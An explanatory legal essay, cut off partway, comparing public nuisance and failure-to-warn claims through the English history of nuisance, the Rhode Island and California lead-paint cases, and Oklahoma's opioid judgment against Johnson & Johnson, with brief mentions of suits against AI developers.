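# Public nuisance and failure to warn as legal answers to society-wide technological hazards, from lead paint to frontier AI

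## What public nuisance and failure to warn each require

Public nuisance and failure to warn are claims in tort law, the part of civil law that holds people and companies liable for harm they cause outside any contract. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a public right, one that everyone holds in common, such as passage on a highway or clean air. The plaintiff is usually a government. In a failure-to-warn case, the plaintiff is usually an injured person who claims that a maker or seller did not adequately warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. Since the 1990s, American states, counties and cities have brought public nuisance claims against companies that sold cigarettes, guns, lead paint, opioids and fossil fuels, and against social media companies. By 2026, plaintiffs were bringing both kinds of claim against AI developers. Most of this law is state law,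 so a complaint that succeeds in one state can fail in another.

A factory that makes an industrial solvent with a lung-damaging vapor could face both kinds of claim. Suppose the factory is on the edge of a town and the vapor drifts over the streets and the school. The residents bought nothing from the factory, and a warning would do them little good, because they would still have to breathe. They need the fumes to stop, and a court can order that in a public nuisance suit. The factory also sells the solvent in tins. If a painter opens an unlabeled tin in a closed room and ends up in the hospital, the public at large has lost nothing, but the painter has a case for failure to warn, because a label saying to open the windows might have prevented the injury.

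### Where public nuisance came from

Public nuisance began as a wrong against the English Crown. Kendrick, in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), traces it to the twelfth century, along with private nuisance, which protects a landowner's use of land. The first public cases concerned intrusions on royal property and on public roads, which also belonged to the king. By the mid-1300s, public nuisance also covered interference with a public market and smoke from a lime pit that bothered a whole town, a case similar to that of the solvent factory.

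Public nuisances were criminal matters, but Parliament did not have to list an offense in advance. A court could decide in the nuisance proceeding itself that the conduct harmed the public. The offenses came to vary widely. William Blackstone's 1769 list included blocked rivers, hogs in market towns, fireworks, unlicensed stage plays and eavesdroppers.

Private people gained a way to sue over a public nuisance through a case of 1535. A man complained that someone had blocked the highway between his house and his fields. The chief justice would have dismissed the claim because the nuisance affected all the king's subjects. If one of them could sue, he reasoned, they all could, and the defendant would pay a hundred times for one act. Another judge, Fitzherbert, disagreed. He gave the example of a man riding at night who falls with his horse into a ditch someone has dug across the road. Fitzherbert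 thought the rider should be able to sue because he had suffered more than anybody else.

Later lawyers sided with Fitzherbert, and his example of the rider became the standard illustration of the special injury rule, which lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only for harm different in kind from the public's. Fitzherbert himself wrote of "greater hurt", which sounds like a difference of degree. The stricter requirement of a difference in kind owes more to Edward Coke and Blackstone, who retold the case in the following centuries.

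The move from criminal to civil proceedings had a practical cause. A prosecution punishes the polluter, while the neighbors mostly want the pollution gone, and for that they needed an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The first recorded attempt, in 1752, concerned a "hospital" where people went to catch smallpox on purpose and so become immune. A neighbor who did not care to join them asked the court of chancery to close it. The court refused to hear the neighbor in his own name and pointed to the attorney general as the proper plaintiff. Suits in the attorney general's name then multiplied, and in the nineteenth century they largely displaced prosecutions, partly because, as Kendrick notes, a corporation was much easier to sue than to prosecute. (England still has a criminal branch, but a statutory one. As Lord Leggatt explained in the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent)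 v McCafferty and others (Appellants)* (2026), an Act of 2022 replaced the old common law crime.)

American governments made active use of the civil suit. Georgia sued two copper companies in Tennessee for releasing sulfurous gas that damaged its forests and crops, and the US Supreme Court sided with Georgia in 1907. In 1895 the same court had approved an injunction against a national railway strike by likening the strike to the obstruction of a highway. Both cases matter when judging whether the flexibility of public nuisance is an advantage, since that flexibility also helped the government restrain a strike.

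### The elements of a public nuisance

Most American discussions of public nuisance start from section 821B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which defines it as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general ...". A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and courts may adopt it or ignore it. William Prosser, who drafted this one, wanted to limit public nuisance to criminal interferences with public rights. Some members objected at the institute's 1970 meeting that this would block environmental suits. Prosser resigned soon afterwards, and the final version of 1979 has no such limit.

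The requirement of a public right limits that definition more than any other part. A large number of victims is not enough to create a public right. The comments to section 821B give the example of a polluted stream. If the pollution only deprives fifty or a hundred landowners along the bank of the use of the water, each loss is private. If it kills the fish in a navigable river, the whole community loses the right to fish there, and the nuisance is public. A town's residents clearly share a right to clean air. It is much harder to say whether they share a right not to suffer from thousands of separate purchases of a harmful product, and most modern defendants raise this question.

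Unreasonableness is looser. Section 821B offers three circumstances, any of which may support a finding:

- The conduct significantly interferes with public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience.
- A statute, ordinance or regulation already forbids the conduct.
- The conduct is continuing or has a long-lasting effect, and the defendant knows or has reason to know that it significantly affects the public right.

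Only the last of these mentions what the defendant knew. Under the first, a lawful business can be a nuisance because of its effects.

The plaintiff must also connect the defendant to the interference. In California, the plaintiff need only show that the defendant created the nuisance or helped create it, and that this conduct was a substantial factor in bringing it about. Some states, but not California, also require that the defendant controlled the thing causing the nuisance when the harm occurred.

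California matters more than other states because so many of the large suits were brought in its courts, and its statutes are old and broad. *California Civil Code § 3479* defines a nuisance as anything that is "injurious to health", is indecent or offensive to the senses, or hinders people in using their property, if it interferes with "the comfortable enjoyment of life or property". Unlawfully blocking a navigable river or a public street is also a nuisance. Under *California Civil Code § 3480*, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or neighborhood at once, or "any considerable number of persons", even if some of them suffer more than others. *California Civil Code § 3494*, unchanged since 1872, lets "any public body or officer authorized thereto by law" abate a public nuisance.

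California's courts require more than an effect on a considerable number of persons, which alone would seem easier to show than what the Restatement requires. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about an injunction against gang activity, the California Supreme Court described public nuisances as interferences with rights common to the public, and required the interference to be both substantial and unreasonable. An interference is substantial if it causes significant harm, and unreasonable if the gravity of the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct. The solvent factory's lawyers would therefore point to the jobs it provides and the solvent's uses, and the court would have to weigh those against the harm to residents' lungs.

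The fault that a plaintiff must prove is the least settled part of public nuisance. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2025), quote leading cases that are not fully consistent. One court described nuisance as either a negligent or an intentional tort. Another held that a defendant may be liable without any negligence. In the state's lead-paint litigation, the test was whether the defendant "knowingly created or assisted in the creation of" the interference. If a nuisance claim rests on the same facts about lack of care as a negligence claim, it succeeds or fails with the negligence claim. A government suing a manufacturer will do better with proof of knowledge, whatever minimum level of fault the law requires.

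A permit gives a company only limited protection against a nuisance claim. California excuses acts done under the express authority of a statute, but its courts apply this defense only when the legislature must have contemplated the very act that caused the injury. For example, a general license to make solvent would not protect a company that poisoned the air with it.

### The narrower Restatement and the quarrel over products

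In 2020 the American Law Institute published another volume, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm, with a much narrower section on public nuisance. Under section 8, a person who has lost money can recover if the defendant's wrongful conduct harmed or obstructed a public resource or public property and the loss is distinct in kind from what the affected community suffered. This covers cases such as a closed harbor or a spill in a fishing ground, but not harm from products. A comment to the section calls public nuisance "an inapt vehicle for addressing the conduct at issue" in cases over products such as tobacco, firearms and lead paint, and leaves mass harm from dangerous products to products liability. It adds that most courts have rejected such claims.

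It is unclear how much weight the comment should carry against a state attorney general, because Section 8 deals with claims for economic loss, and a government that asks a court to remove a hazard is not obviously making one. Still, the comment names the suits that governments had been bringing, and defendants can quote it as the legal profession's considered view.

Kendrick thinks the profession got this wrong. Lists of nuisances included harmful products centuries ago. William Sheppard, writing in the 1660s, listed butchers, brewers and apothecaries who sold goods unfit for human consumption. Kendrick would base the modern claim on the ordinary tort principle that someone who creates a risk takes on a duty to deal with it, and would allow the claim where a product endangers the public and not merely particular individuals. Merrill (2023) replies that the modern claim breaks with the past.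 In Merrill's account, legislatures once used the public nuisance label to direct prosecutors at particular objectionable enterprises, such as gunpowder stores in cities, whereas the "new public nuisance" rests on an extraordinarily broad definition of the wrong.

Kendrick has the stronger historical argument. But a butcher selling bad meat in a town market is very different from a company selling a lawful product in fifty states, and Merrill's concern about breadth would remain even if the historical support were perfect. A federal appeals court raised the same concern in 1993, when it warned that nuisance could "devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". That has not happened so far, mostly because judges have rejected so many of these claims.

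### Who may sue, and what a court can order

*On Being a Nuisance* (Goldberg, 2024) separates government enforcement actions from private tort suits, and much confusion about public nuisance comes from treating them as the same thing. A government can sue without having been injured itself. Under *Code of Civil Procedure section 731*, a California district attorney, county counsel or city attorney may sue in the name of the people to abate a public nuisance in the county or city. A private person must satisfy the special injury rule, which *California Civil Code Section 3490-3496* (2009) preserves in the spirit of Fitzherbert by allowing a private suit if the nuisance is "specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise".

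The rule can have the perverse effect of letting fewer people sue when a polluter spreads harm more widely. In 1971 a California court refused to let neighbors of a fiberglass plant sue over emissions that they said worsened their allergies and breathing problems, because everyone in the area breathed the same air and the neighbors' harm differed only in degree. In 2009 another California court said that if the earlier decision barred people with personal injuries from suing to abate a public nuisance, it was wrong. Landowners can also avoid the rule when a nuisance is both public and private, because they can sue over the private nuisance to their own land no matter how many neighbors are also harmed.

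Abatement means removing or reducing the nuisance under a court order to prevent further harm, while damages compensate for injury already done. A court could order the solvent factory to fit filters as abatement, or to pay last winter's hospital bills as damages. In California, a suit in the people's name can win only abatement and cannot recover even the money a city has already spent on cleanup.

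The line between abatement and damages blurs when the remedy is money. A court may order a defendant to pay into an abatement fund to remove a hazard that still exists. Defendants argue that this is damages under another name, but California courts have held that it is not, as long as the money pays only for future removal, not past harm. Abatement is an equitable remedy, historically granted by judges in chancery courts, so a California defendant facing only an abatement claim gets no jury. The amount owed depends on the cost of removal rather than the number of victims, and it may be far more than any group of injured people could prove in damages. Courts in some other states have let governments recover damages as well.

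Because abatement addresses future harm, a plaintiff can sue before the harm occurs. Merrill argues in *Public Nuisance as Risk Regulation* that this was a central function of the doctrine. In his account, the common law generally waited for actual harm, and public nuisance imperfectly filled the gap by covering people who had only created a risk, such as by keeping gunpowder in the middle of a city. Some courts will also hear claims for anticipatory nuisance, which seek to stop a threatened nuisance before it does harm.

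### What a failure-to-warn plaintiff must prove

Failure to warn belongs to products liability, the law of injuries from defective goods, which has its own Restatement. Steenson's *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (1998) goes through that Restatement section by section. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing flaw, its design, or inadequate instructions or warnings. A painter harmed by an unlabeled tin of paint can bring the claim in negligence or in strict liability, which in principle requires no proof of carelessness. For warnings, the two differ little because both depend on what the maker could have known.

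The painter must first show that the maker had a duty to warn. Makers must warn of dangers that buyers would not recognize for themselves, such as an odorless vapor, but not of obvious ones, such as a knife's sharp edge. The painter must then show that the maker knew or should have known of the danger. Courts hold a manufacturer to the scientific knowledge available when it sold the product, so it has no duty to warn of a danger that nobody could have discovered at that time. Finally, the painter must show that the warning was inadequate. This is easy if the tin had no warning, but in most real cases there was one, and the parties argue over whether it understated the danger or went to the purchasing department and never reached the person using the product.

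Last, the painter must prove that an adequate warning would have made a difference. This requires showing that the painter would have seen the label, understood it and opened a window in response, and that the open window would have prevented the injury. Courts in a number of states make this easier by presuming that people read and heed adequate warnings. The maker can rebut that presumption, for instance with evidence that the painter never read labels or already knew about the vapor.

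A failure-to-warn claim also requires an injury. In *County of Santa Clara v. Atlantic Richfield Co*, a 2006 lead-paint decision, a judge writing separately explained that a person may know of wrongdoing before any damage follows, but has no complete claim in negligence or strict products liability until there is "appreciable, nonspeculative, present injury". For example, a painter who notices that a tin has no warning and never opens it has no claim.

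This test suits the painter's case reasonably well but the town's badly, because the last step requires causation. If the maker had mailed every household a frank and accurate letter about the fumes, the residents would still have breathed the same air unless they moved away. A court applying the test honestly would therefore have to find that the missing letter did not cause their illness.

Now suppose the solvent harms the town through other people's use of it. Hundreds of workshops pour the waste down the drain, and it gets into the wells. In many states, including California, people can sue over a defective product they never used. But the warning would have gone to the workshops, so the townspeople must prove how the workshops would have responded to it. A label might not have changed what they did, since they saved money by using the drain and did not drink from the wells. With hundreds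 of workshops, it may also be impossible to tell whose waste made which person ill. And if the maker had printed a perfect warning that the workshops ignored, the warning claim would fail even though the wells were still poisoned. A nuisance claim can survive an adequate warning because it is based on the condition of the water.

A California appeals court considered a similar question in 2004, in a suit by Modesto's redevelopment agency against makers of dry-cleaning solvents and equipment over contaminated sewers. The agency sued under a cleanup statute, which the court interpreted in light of nuisance law. The court held that selling solvent without telling dry cleaners how to dispose of it did not amount to helping create a nuisance, and that such complaints belonged under products liability. Makers could be liable if they had instructed dry cleaners to use the drain or had designed machines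 to discharge there. On that view, a government suing for nuisance must show that the company did more than fail to warn.

| | Public nuisance | Failure to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | Usually a state, county or city; a private person only with special injury | The injured person, or the family after a death |
| Fault | Varies by state; knowledge is the safest thing to prove, and some courts accept less | The maker knew or should have known of the danger and did not warn adequately |
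| Causal link | The defendant's conduct helped create the condition | An adequate warning would have changed what someone did, and so prevented the injury |
| Remedy | Abatement, sometimes through a fund; damages in some states, or for special injury | Damages |
| When a suit can start | Once the interference exists, and sometimes when it only threatens | After an injury |

Lawsuits over tobacco and guns brought public nuisance into product cases on a large scale. All fifty states sued the cigarette companies in the 1990s, with nuisance among the central claims. Kendrick puts the settlements at $246 billion, although a federal court in Texas that ruled on the nuisance theory rejected it. Cities used the same theory against gun makers, with mixed results. Ohio's supreme court revived Cincinnati's claim in 2002, but the Illinois Supreme Court threw out Chicago's in 2004.

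## Lead paint: why Rhode Island lost and California won

Courts in several states heard lead paint suits on much the same facts but disagreed about the law. Rhode Island's supreme court threw out a jury verdict against three manufacturers in 2008. California's courts held three manufacturers liable, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million. Sherwin-Williams and NL Industries were defendants in both cases. The two states' courts disagreed about whether the public has a right to homes free of poisonous paint, and whether a company can be liable for harm from a product it no longer controls.

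### Why ordinary product suits failed

Most of the danger came from white lead, a pigment that the body absorbs easily. Through the 1940s, paint contained as much as 50 percent lead. All paint eventually breaks down, and opening and shutting windows and doors grinds it into dust. Small children get the dust on their hands and then in their mouths. According to the evidence in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), the resulting brain damage is irreversible, and there is no safe level of exposure. The United States banned lead paint in 1978, but the ban did not remove paint already on the walls.

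The hazard has shrunk considerably since then. At the California trial, the companies showed that the average lead level in young children's blood had fallen from 15 micrograms per deciliter in the late 1970s to about 1 by 2010. One of their experts blamed leaded gasoline, not paint, for most of the lead in dust and soil. The governments replied that about 22,000 California children under six still had levels above 4.5 in 2010, and that a child with a high reading has already been harmed.

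Families of children poisoned by lead paint could rarely win product liability suits because the law, with few exceptions, makes a company pay only for injuries from its own products, and families usually could not prove who had made the paint or pigment their child swallowed. Some asked for market-share liability, under which each manufacturer pays in proportion to its sales. Courts had accepted this approach in some cases over the drug DES. But as of 2006, only one court had extended it to lead paint, according to Arnold & Porter (2006), a law firm that defends manufacturers.

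Governments had trouble with time limits. According to the California Supreme Court, Santa Clara County and other California public bodies originally claimed fraud, strict liability, negligence and unfair business practices as well as public nuisance, and the trial court rejected every claim. An appeal in 2006 revived the nuisance claim but not the claim under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a California statute that lets certain plaintiffs seek orders against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The UCL Practitioner's *New UCL statute of limitations decision* (2006) reports that the appeals court held the UCL claim to be too late. Public nuisance avoids that problem in California because no lapse of time can legalize a nuisance that actually obstructs a public right.

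### The Rhode Island verdict and its reversal

Rhode Island's attorney general sued in 1999, and the case went to a four-month jury trial. In closing, the state's lawyer told jurors that the companies had known their pigment killed children and had chosen to sell it anyway, according to the transcript quoted in *Getting the Lead Out*. On February 22, 2006, the jury found that the "cumulative presence" of lead pigment on Rhode Island's buildings was a public nuisance. It also found that Sherwin-Williams, NL and Millennium Holdings had caused or substantially contributed to the nuisance, according to the Rhode Island Superior Court's *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (2007). Because the nuisance was this cumulative presence, the state did not have to show which company's pigment was in which house.

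The state wanted the companies to remove or permanently enclose the lead paint in roughly 240,000 homes. Advocates and officials expected this to take four years and 10,000 workers, according to Claims Journal's *R.I. Lead Paint Ruling Ends Multibillion Dollar Cleanup* (2008). The estimated cost was $2.4 billion, or about $10,000 a home.

None of that work happened, because four justices of the Rhode Island Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict in *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (2008). According to the Federalist Society's summary of the opinion, a plaintiff had to prove an unreasonable interference, a right common to the general public, causation, and that the defendant controlled the thing causing the nuisance when the damage occurred. The justices found that the state had not properly alleged either a public right or control.

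The Rhode Island Supreme Court defined a public right as a right to shared resources, such as air, water or public rights of way. To be a public nuisance, an interference must deprive the whole community of something to which everyone is entitled. On this view, a child poisoned at home has suffered a private injury, however many other children are poisoned the same way. In the Restatement's example of a polluted stream, the families resemble the landowners who each lose the use of the water, not the community that loses its fishing.

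The justices held that the state had alleged no facts showing that the companies controlled the pigment when it harmed children. The companies had sold it decades earlier, and owners and landlords had since decided whether to maintain the walls. Requiring control makes some sense in public nuisance law, where the main remedy is removal, because a pigment maker cannot enter someone else's house and replace the windows. The companies had argued at trial that the state could already punish landlords who neglected their property.

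The Rhode Island General Assembly had also chosen to act through landlords. Its *Right to housing where lead hazards are corrected* gives pregnant women and families with children under six a right to such housing. Since November 2005, at-risk households that rent have been able to seek a court order against an owner who does not comply. The right belongs to particular households, and they can enforce it only against the owner.

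The justices concluded that the trial judge should have dismissed the suit at the outset, nine years earlier, which would have avoided a very long trial. Their opinion quoted Benjamin Cardozo's warning against judges who behave like knights-errant. Bexis (2008), a defense lawyer writing under a pen name, was delighted because he had ended all his public nuisance briefs with that quotation for about a decade. Sebok (2008), in *How and Why the Supreme Court of Rhode Island Made the Right Decision*, called the court's reasoning "rich and durable", and Oklahoma's supreme court later relied on it in an opioid case.

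The control requirement is the harsher of the two holdings. Suppose workshops pour a solvent into a navigable river and kill the fish. This clearly interferes with a public right, but the solvent's maker gave up control when it sold the drums, so the claim against it fails even if it told the workshops to dump the solvent there. That rule seems too broad. The Rhode Island Supreme Court could have rejected the paint claim solely because it found no interference with a public right.

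Other state courts had already rejected similar suits. In 2007 New Jersey's supreme court dismissed claims by a group of municipalities, partly because it also required defendants to have control of the nuisance. The state's legislature had declared lead paint in homes a public nuisance but had made property owners responsible for it. The court also said that failure-to-warn claims belong in products liability. The same year, Missouri's supreme court rejected St. Louis's public nuisance claim for the cost of assessing and removing lead paint because the city could not identify who had made the paint, the same problem that had defeated individual families.

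### How California defined the wrong

By the time the California case reached trial in 2013, paint makers had defeated similar suits in seven other states, according to Carrier Management (2013). The ten California cities and counties relied on *County of Santa Clara v. Atlantic Richfield Company* (2006), the California Court of Appeal ruling that had revived their claim.

The 2006 ruling had to distinguish the Modesto dry-cleaning decision, which had allowed nuisance claims only where makers did more than fail to warn, such as instructing customers to use a product hazardously. The court decided that the paint makers' alleged conduct was similar to giving such instructions. It based liability on their "affirmative promotion of lead paint for interior use" while knowing of the hazard. It called this "far more egregious" than making a defective product or failing to warn about one.

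Judge James Kleinberg heard the case without a jury in the summer of 2013. He cleared Atlantic Richfield and DuPont and held Sherwin-Williams, NL and ConAgra liable. ConAgra was a defendant as the successor to Fuller, a West Coast paint company. When the three appealed, the appeals court examined separately what each company had known and promoted.

**Knowledge.** The plaintiffs had to prove actual knowledge. They could do so with circumstantial evidence, but only if it showed that a company must have known of the danger. Proof that it should have known was not enough. The appeal judges relied on a series of documents:

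- In 1900 Sherwin-Williams's internal magazine called white lead "a deadly cumulative poison" and noted that it tended to crumble from painted surfaces.
- In 1910 a congressional committee considered a bill to put a skull and crossbones on products containing white lead. A lawyer for practically all the country's paint manufacturers opposed the label as unnecessary and likely to frighten consumers.
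- In 1914 an official of the manufacturers' own association published a speech calling white lead dust in a room "very dangerous" to the people living there.
- In the 1930s the Lead Industries Association, a trade group to which all three companies belonged, informed its members that children were often poisoned by paint on toys, cradles and woodwork. In 1937 the head of the group asked people at a conference on lead poisoning not to discuss what they had learned there.

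The companies argued that this was hindsight. Doctors had no blood test for lead until the 1930s, and one defense expert testified that nobody recognized household dust as a route to children until 1974. The judges answered that a company could be liable without understanding exactly how the paint would poison children, as long as it knew that lead paint inside homes put them at serious risk.

That seems right, although the evidence was stronger for the 1930s than for 1914. The 1914 speaker also believed that painters had largely stopped using the most crumbly kind of white lead on walls and ceilings. The appeal judges inferred that leading companies must have known what their industry knew. They had to accept any reasonable inference by the trial judge, and this one was reasonable.

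To prove promotion, the plaintiffs submitted hundreds of advertisements, but the judges discounted many of them. Some recommended lead paint only for exteriors, some praised a brand without naming a paint, and some were for paints that nobody had shown to contain lead. The judges also refused to hold Fuller responsible for advertisements that hardware stores had placed on their own.

The remaining evidence against NL was strong. In 1929 it published a children's paint book in which its mascot, the Dutch Boy, helped children paint their playroom with white lead. The book had a coupon for children to give their parents. NL's 1950 handbook still recommended white lead for interiors. Fuller's 1931 brochure gave directions for using its lead paint inside homes.

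The evidence against Sherwin-Williams was much thinner, consisting mainly of 1904 newspaper advertisements that recommended a lead paint for "inside" use and the company's payments from 1937 to 1941 toward a trade association campaign. The campaign persuaded lumber, window and door manufacturers to recommend white lead to their customers. Its organizers reported distributing two million leaflets and arranging for labels on 20 million window sashes and doors, the surfaces that produce the most dangerous dust.

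### Control, public rights, causation and speech

In California, as the court repeated in ConAgra, a defendant can be liable for a nuisance without owning or controlling the property or being in a position to abate the nuisance. The court dealt with the practical problem of removal by ordering the companies to pay for others to do the work in the homes of owners who volunteered. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the same body of law.

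The public right was a harder question for the California judges. The companies argued that the public has no right to be inside a private home, so nobody can be exercising a public right there. The judges replied that the community has a right to "housing that does not poison children". They considered housing an essential community resource, like water, electricity or sewers, and added that people could hardly get water or electricity without it.

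This is the weakest part of the opinion, because a house serves the family inside it, while a water main serves a whole town at once. The same argument could turn almost any necessity into a shared resource, including food and medicine. The judges had better support in California's nuisance statute, which covers anything injurious to health that affects a considerable number of people. They noted that Rhode Island's narrower view of public rights did not fit that definition.

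The companies argued that too much had happened since their advertisements appeared for the advertisements to have caused the hazard. Painters had chosen the paint, and owners had then neglected or sanded it. The court asked only whether each company's promotion had been a substantial factor in creating the hazard, and in California even "a very minor force" can qualify if it actually contributed. The judges accepted the trade association's boasts to its members that its campaigns worked, and inferred that at least some people had followed the companies' advice.

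This approach also made it unnecessary to identify who had made the paint in a particular bedroom, because the wrong was promoting lead paint for interiors, and some of the promotion was generic. Each company was liable for the whole cleanup unless it could prove a reasonable way to divide the harm. Sherwin-Williams tried to do so with a statistician who attributed to it 6,732 of the 217,784 tons of lead used in California since 1894. (The opinion gives this as ".1 percent", but the figures work out to about 3 percent.) The judges rejected the calculation because most lead had gone into things other than house paint, so a company's share of all lead showed little about its responsibility for painted homes.

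The companies also claimed that their advertisements were protected speech. The First Amendment gives commercial speech less protection than other speech, and none if it is misleading. The judges reasoned that recommending lead paint for interiors necessarily implied that it was safe there. A company was liable only if it knew otherwise, so any advertisement that made it liable was also misleading and therefore unprotected. The order also did not restrict the companies' future advertising.

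The judges also rejected the companies' argument that lead paint had been legal and that the judgment was retroactive. They pointed out that creating a public nuisance had been unlawful in California since the 1800s. They said the judgment punished nobody and only made the companies clean up a hazard they had helped to create.

### From $1.15 billion to $305 million

In January 2014 Judge Kleinberg ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion, up from $1.1 billion in his tentative ruling, according to Claims Journal's *California Judge Ups Lead Paint Verdict to $1.15B* (2014). The money was to go into an abatement fund for lead inspections, education and repairs in the ten cities and counties. Workers would replace windows and doors covered in lead paint, but only stabilize the paint on large surfaces such as walls. The program would last four years, and any money left over would go back to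 the companies.

The appeal judges accepted the fund because it paid only for future work. Kleinberg could have ordered the companies to do the repairs themselves, but a court would have struggled to supervise them.

The companies had also demanded a jury, citing English cases in which chancery judges would not act until a jury had found a nuisance. In one, from 1834, the chancellor refused to stop a plan to drain lowlands with steam engines, though opponents feared it would damage the riverbanks. The California judges considered such cases different because the harm was only a prediction and the project might have proved useful. Lead paint was already poisoning children, and removing it would not prevent any worthwhile activity. By this reasoning, the case for a jury is stronger when a government wants to stop a new project than when it wants to clean up an existing hazard.

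The judges reduced what the companies owed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that any of the three had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950. The judges would not assume that earlier advertisements had remained effective for another thirty years, so they limited the fund to homes built before 1951 and told the trial court to recalculate it.

In May 2018 the plaintiffs announced a $60 million settlement with NL and calculated that Sherwin-Williams and ConAgra would still owe $670 million, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *CA Cities and Counties announce settlement agreement with NL Industries* (2018). The companies proposed $409 million for the whole fund. In September Judge Thomas Kuhnle adopted their figure but still ordered NL to pay along with the other two, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sherwin-Williams, ConAgra to Pay $409 Million in Lead Paint Case* (2018).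 California's supreme court had refused to review the case in February. The companies asked the US Supreme Court to review it in July, and that court also refused in October, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Herrera statement on U.S. Supreme Court denying review of lead paint case* (2018).

The companies had meanwhile sponsored a ballot initiative for November 2018. According to the County of Santa Clara, it would have canceled the judgment and had the state borrow $3.9 billion to clean up lead paint at taxpayers' expense. The companies later withdrew it.

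The case ended in July 2019 with a $305 million settlement, according to the County of Santa Clara's *California Counties and Cities Announce Groundbreaking $305 Million Settlement*. Schneyer (2019) reported for Reuters that the companies would pay over six years, starting with $75 million, and admitted no wrongdoing. The total was about three-quarters of the recalculated fund and just over a quarter of the original order. The local figures in the ConAgra opinion add up to roughly 1.5 million homes built before 1950, so the settlement comes to about $200 per home, compared with $10,000 in the Rhode Island plan, though not every old house needs repairs.

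In return for accepting less, the governments could spend the money on newer homes and exterior paint, and none of it would go back to the companies. They could also use it to help children who already had lead poisoning, whereas the court-ordered fund had been lawful because it did not pay for past harm.

### Whether promotion with knowledge differs from failure to warn

The 1950 cutoff is the best evidence that promoting lead paint and failing to warn about it are different wrongs. NL and Sherwin-Williams kept selling lead paint until 1972. NL claimed that lead paint carried a label against interior use from 1955, but the industry standard it cited did not require one. If the companies' wrong had been their silence about the danger, it would have continued through those years, and they would have owed money for houses built in the 1950s and 1960s. They did not, because nobody could find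 an advertisement from that period recommending lead paint for interiors. The distinction cut the fund by $741 million when it was recalculated from the original order.

The same distinction had protected gun makers in 2005, when a different panel of California appeal judges rejected a nuisance claim against them because nothing connected their conduct to any crime or injury. The ConAgra judges added that the gun makers, unlike the paint companies, had not promoted their products for a dangerous use.

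But silence about the danger was still part of what made the promotion wrongful. The judges called the advertisements misleading because the ads implied that the paint was safe. If every can had carried the skull and crossbones proposed in 1910, an advertisement for nursery paint would have been appalling but not obviously misleading, and the court's answer on free speech would have failed. The judges did not have to decide what happens when a company discloses a danger and promotes the dangerous use anyway. A warning on the can might have deterred a buyer in 1930, but it would not have protected a child born in 2010 in a house that was painted anyway.

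Promotion is also an unreliable test when the dangerous use of a product is the normal one. Companies generally advertise products for the purposes people buy them for, so a plaintiff who can prove that a company knew of the danger may not need to prove much else. The case against Sherwin-Williams came close to this, since a few old advertisements and some payments to a trade association were enough to make it liable for the whole cleanup.

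The California test therefore requires more proof of fault than a failure-to-warn claim does, but less proof of causation. A company that merely should have known of the danger is not liable. But the government does not have to identify a particular can of paint, buyer or child, or prove that anyone would have heeded a warning label. It only has to show that the companies urged a use they knew was dangerous, and that enough people followed the advice for it to contribute to the hazard.

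## Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson: the opioid verdict and its reversal

In California, paint companies had to pay because they had promoted a use of their product that they knew was dangerous. Oklahoma's attorney general proved something similar against Johnson & Johnson (J&J) in 2019, when a judge found that the company had marketed opioid painkillers with false and misleading claims. But in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), five justices of the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out the $465 million judgment and rejected almost every part of the state's theory. Their opinion is one of the fullest statements of the case against product-based nuisance claims, which target the making, promotion or sale of a lawful product.

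### One claim, one defendant and no jury

Oklahoma sued three groups of opioid makers in June 2017. The state alleged that they had misrepresented the risk of addiction and told doctors that its classic signs might be "pseudoaddiction", meaning undertreated pain that called for more opioids. Purdue Pharma settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million. That left Johnson & Johnson as the remaining defendant. It had sold a fentanyl patch and two lines of painkiller tablets, and its drugs made up about 3 percent of the state's opioid prescriptions.

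The state dropped every claim except public nuisance, which led to a trial without a jury. According to the Oklahoma Attorney General, Teva accepted a trial by judge because the state now wanted only abatement. Only J&J asked for a jury, and Judge Thad Balkman denied the request.

Oklahoma's 1910 nuisance statute resembles California's and has nearly the same test for when a nuisance is public, but it also requires wrongdoing. It defines a nuisance as "unlawfully doing an act, or omitting to perform a duty", where the act or omission has one of several results, such as that it "annoys, injures or endangers the comfort, repose, health, or safety of others". Balkman did not think the state had to show interference with property, according to the ABA Journal's *$572M verdict against Johnson & Johnson in opioid suit*.

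After a 33-day trial, Balkman found that J&J had misled doctors in advertising for its own drugs and in "unbranded" material that promoted opioids in general. Oklahoma doctors testified that they had relied on this information and would prescribe differently today. Both sides agreed that opioid prescription sales in the state had quadrupled between 1994 and 2006. Announcing the ruling in August 2019, Balkman blamed the company for higher rates of addiction, overdose deaths and babies born in withdrawal, and called the crisis a "temporary public nuisance that can be abated", according to NonDoc's *Read the full Johnson & Johnson opioid ruling by Judge Thad Balkman*.

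### How one year came to $465 million

J&J had stopped promoting opioids several years before the trial, so an injunction against its marketing would have achieved nothing. Balkman instead ordered the company to pay for one year of a plan that state officials had designed. KGOU, an Oklahoma public radio station, listed its main items:

- about $264 million for addiction treatment
- $103 million for pain management benefits
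- $57 million for universal screening
- $20 million for the care of newborns in withdrawal
- $11 million for investigation and regulation

With the smaller items, the total was $572,102,028. For one of those items, education services, Balkman had entered $107 million instead of $107,000, according to News 9's *Cleveland Co. Expected To Release Additional Opioid Ruling* (2019). He admitted the mistake, and the final judgment in November came to $465 million.

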